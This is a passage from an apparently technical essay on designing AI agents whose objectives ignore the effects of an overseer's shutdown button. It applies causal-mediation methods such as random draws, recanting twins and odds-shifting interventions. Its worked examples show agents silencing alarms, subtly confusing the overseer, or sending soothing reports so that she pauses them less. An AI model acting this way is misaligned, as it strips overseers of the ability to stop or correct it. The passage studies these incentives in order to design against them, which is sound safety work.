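Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't identify their objective beyond a single time step. They note that further assumptions can identify it, and that designers can build these into a simulator. For instance, a simulator can replay the same random numbers under both plans. But simulators built on Model 1 and Model 2 would produce different scores, and no data on real overseers could show which was right.

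### Drawing the presses at random

One repair is to stop asking what would have happened in this particular run. The agent instead draws the presses at random from the histories that the baseline plan produces:

score(π) = E[U(π, G)]

G has the same distribution as B(π0), but is drawn separately from the run in which π is evaluated. Statisticians call effects defined this way randomised interventional effects. For the warehouse, the reckless plan then scores exactly 13.5, because a separate draw can't be linked to the short cuts. Designers can estimate this score from experiments that run each plan and force the presses.

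The draw can still depend on whatever was known before the agent acted. If the agent sees the coin first, it draws from runs with the same result, and again makes paperclips on heads and staples on tails. But the draw no longer tracks events that nobody had recorded before the agent acted. Armstrong and O'Rourke's baseline rule partly works this way. Their agent uses everything it has seen to infer how the world started out, then averages over whatever could have followed under the baseline plan. It would respond to a coin that had landed before the run began, but not to one tossed later.

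*Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (Díaz, 2023) describes a flaw in random draws that Miles found in 2022. These draws can show an effect through a variable even if no individual has one. Suppose the button is disconnected at half of all sites, and overseers there press it whenever the agent is noisy. At the other sites the button works, but nobody ever presses it. The log doesn't show which kind of site it is until the agent has acted, so the draws can't depend on the kind of site.

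Noise does not change the outcome through the button at any site. But if the baseline plan is noisy, half of the drawn histories contain a press, and half of those are assigned to sites where the button works. The agent therefore expects a press to stop it in a quarter of runs. It would accept a loss of 1 to make preparations that prevent a loss of 5 when a press stops it, since the expected benefit is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, even though no press ever stops it.

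Díaz instead proposes intervening on the arrows of the diagram, which changes the information that one variable passes to another without changing the variable itself. Similarly, researchers studying hiring discrimination send employers CVs with randomly chosen names, which changes what employers learn about an applicant's race without changing anybody's race.

For a button, this means changing what the overseer sees. The alarm in the run behaves as it normally would and affects the utility as usual, but the overseer receives a copy of the record drawn at random from runs of the baseline plan. Later work calls this copy a recanting twin. At the noisy sites, the agent's conduct doesn't affect the wiring, so the overseer can keep the real information about the wiring and hear only the baseline's noise. Overseers with a working button then never press it, and the agent no longer has an incentive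 to make the unnecessary preparations.

In the warehouse, the twin's alarm sounds with probability 0.1, so the reckless plan is again worth 13.5. More generally, if the overseer responds only to the record, showing her a twin gives the same score as drawing the press itself. Both repairs replace the original quantity with one that experiments can determine. If another plan were worth 13.2, the agent would choose the reckless plan instead, even though the reckless plan might be worth only 13 with the presses matched to the run.

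Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, checked how much this substitution matters in general. They proved that the twin version and the original agree exactly in linear models where the two intermediate variables don't interact. They then simulated 320 settings without these restrictions. Depending on the scenario, the two versions differed in the sign of an effect in 5% to 43% of cases, and in which path had the larger effect in 15% to 56%. These results depended heavily on the correlation between the witness's values under the two treatments, which no experiment can reveal.

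The twin also has to include everything that the overseer reacts to and that affects the outcome. If she notices a strange smell that no sensor records, part of the witness is missing from the logs. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) addresses this harder case.

### Taylor's objective as a random draw

Farquhar and colleagues list Taylor's proposal as a special case of their framework. A short derivation shows that it belongs more precisely with the random draws. Neither Taylor's post nor the Farquhar paper contains this derivation.

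Start with presses that match the run, and group the runs by the history they would have had under the baseline plan:

E[U(π′, B(π0))] = Σ_b Pr(B(π0) = b) × E[U(π′, b) | B(π0) = b]

Now replace B(π0) with a separate draw G from the same distribution. Since G carries no information about the run, the condition in the last term disappears:

E[U(π′, G)] = Σ_b Pr(B(π0) = b) × E[U(π′, b)]

The first factor is the probability of history b when the agent follows π0, or Pr(b | π0). The second is the expected utility of π′ when something forces the presses to equal b, or E[U | do(B = b); π′]. Taking the agent's own plan π as the baseline gives

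v_π(π′) = Σ_b Pr(b | π) × E[U | do(B = b); π′],

which is the objective in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*.

The two scores differ only in the condition B(π0) = b. In the coin game, a press occurs only after heads, so keeping the condition preserves the link between the coin and the button. Taylor's objective drops the condition, so the agent ignores the coin. Drawing the presses separately for each coin result would restore the link without giving the agent any influence over the button.

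Using the agent's own plan as the baseline also undermines the standard proofs that a learning algorithm will settle on a solution. Farquhar and colleagues note that these proofs require the intervention not to depend on the agent's current plan. Taylor's intervention does depend on it, which is why the paperclip agent had to randomise. With a fixed baseline, such a game has an ordinary best plan, but the imagined odds of a press may be wrong.

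### Shifting the odds of a press

The repairs so far replace the overseer's reaction to the agent with her reaction to something else. Another approach keeps her real reaction but makes it weaker. Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental causal effects*, review a type of stochastic intervention that multiplies the odds of treatment by a number δ. If the overseer would press with probability p, given the past, the odds are p/(1 − p). Multiplying them by δ and converting back gives a new probability of

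q = δp / (δp + 1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, the probabilities change as follows.

| Natural probability of a press | Probability after the shift |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.091 |
| 0.9 | 0.474 |
| 0.99 | 0.908 |
| 1 | 1 |

The first and last rows show why this intervention doesn't need positivity. In situations where the overseer always or never presses, the intervention leaves her behavior unchanged, so it never requires a decision that is missing from the logs. Bonvini and colleagues give the example of people on probation, who may attend services such as talk therapy. Some of them have to attend, so it makes little sense to ask what would happen if nobody did. Multiplying the odds doesn't change these people's attendance, but makes attendance more or less likely for everyone else.

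Cancelling half of the overseer's presses at random is similar but lacks this advantage. If she always presses after an alarm, the rule would let half of those runs continue, but the logs contain no runs that continued after an alarm. This rule is a modified treatment policy, which changes the treatment a person would otherwise have received. *Nonparametric Causal Effects Based on Longitudinal Modified Treatment Policies* shows how to design such rules to respect positivity, for instance by raising a patient's exposure only when the higher level is feasible. The shutdown equivalent would cancel presses only in situations where the overseer sometimes doesn't press.

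Modified policies also require a stronger form of sequential ignorability than dynamic regimes do, because the rule uses both the record and the decision the overseer was about to make. Drawing a new decision from the shifted distribution requires only the ordinary form. Interventions that multiply the odds work this way.

Over several steps, "cancel half of the overseer's presses" can mean two things. In the first, the overseer sees what happens after each cancellation and makes her next decision accordingly, and the intervention cancels half of those later presses too. In the second, the intervention cancels half of the presses she would have made if nothing had been cancelled. Sani, Lee and Shpitser (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects Defined by Shift Interventions*, proved that data can always determine the result under the first meaning if the log contains every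 relevant variable. Even with such a log, the data may not determine the result under the second meaning.

The reason is another recanting witness. Suppose the overseer pauses an agent at step 1, and the intervention cancels the pause. Her second decision then depends on the record at step 2 as it would have been after the pause, but the outcome depends on that record as it is without the pause. *General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis* (2024) extends the random twins to modified policies, so the same kind of repair can separate the causal paths of such a policy.

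### How much incentive is left

A shifted press still depends on the real overseer, so the agent still gains by influencing her. Suppose the warehouse overseer now presses after 90% of alarms, and never otherwise. The plans have these values:

| Plan | Natural course | Odds multiplied by 0.1 | Never pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 7.28 | 7.62 | 8 |
| Reckless | 6 | 10.26 | 15 |
| Hide | 14 | 14 | 14 |

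With the shifted odds, the reckless plan is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.526 × 20 = 10.26. Silencing the alarm adds 3.74 to that, compared with 8 under the natural course, so the agent's reason to hide is weaker but still decisive. The agent also no longer has a reason to prefer the careful plan to the reckless one. To make hiding unattractive, the designers would have to reduce δ below 1/81, and the agent would then choose the reckless plan and leave the alarm on. If the overseer always pressed after an alarm, no positive δ would help, because the probability of a press would remain 1.

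The shift can even strengthen the incentive. Suppose a run is worth 10 without a press and 0 with one, and the overseer will press with probability 0.99. The agent can reduce this to 0.9 by confusing her slightly. Under the natural course, this manipulation is worth 0.09 × 10 = 0.9. If the odds of a press are multiplied by 0.1, it lowers the probability from 0.908 to 0.474 and is worth about 4.3. Multiplying the odds by a small number weakens the agent's incentive to influence presses that are already unlikely, but strengthens its incentive to make small changes to the probability of presses that are almost certain.

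A small δ also makes the logs less informative. To estimate the reckless plan's shifted value, each run that continued after an alarm has to count 0.526 / 0.1 = 5.26 times. Each decision can raise a run's weight by at most a factor of 1/δ, but these factors multiply over time. A run that continues through ten alarms without a press counts about 16 million times, and the chance of continuing through all ten is only one in ten billion. The shifted value can be estimated in principle, but no realistic log would give a precise estimate.

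Designers could instead take the odds of a press under the baseline plan, shift them, and draw the presses from the shifted odds. This removes the agent's incentive to influence the overseer, for the same reason as before, but the presses also no longer depend on her reaction to what the agent does.

### Influence without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues emphasise that, under their method, an agent with no incentive to control a variable may still affect it. They connect this limit with Armstrong and Gorman's 2021 warning that such an agent may systematically influence the variable when it carries information about the agent's utility.

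This can happen through a model the agent has learned from its logs. Suppose an agent sends its overseer either honest or soothing reports. After honest reports, she is alert, asks questions and pauses the agent once, and the run is worth 8. After soothing reports, she relaxes, asks nothing and never pauses it, and the run is worth 10. The designers choose honest reports as the baseline, so the agent has to score soothing reports as though the overseer had still paused it once.

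No logged run combines a soothing report with a pause. The agent may have learned that the pause lowers the score by 2, in which case soothing reports score 8 and it gains nothing by sending them. Or it may have learned that the overseer's questions lower the score by 2, in which case soothing reports score 10 and it sends them every time. Both models fit the logs perfectly. An agent with the second model makes its overseer less likely to press, just as it would have without the baseline. A few runs with soothing reports and a forced pause would show which model was right, but the designers would have to know to collect them.

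Influence can also be a side effect, which a better model would not prevent. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is "stable", meaning that an agent with no interest in it is unlikely to harm it much. They tested the method on simulated recommendation systems whose users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Holding the users' preferences at a baseline slowed the drift in what they liked, with little loss of accuracy. But the drift did not stop, and some occurred even when the recommendations were completely random.

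An overseer's attention may be similarly unstable. An agent that sends her hundreds of routine notices a day could teach her to ignore all of them, including the one that should make her press the button, even though her silence doesn't raise its score.
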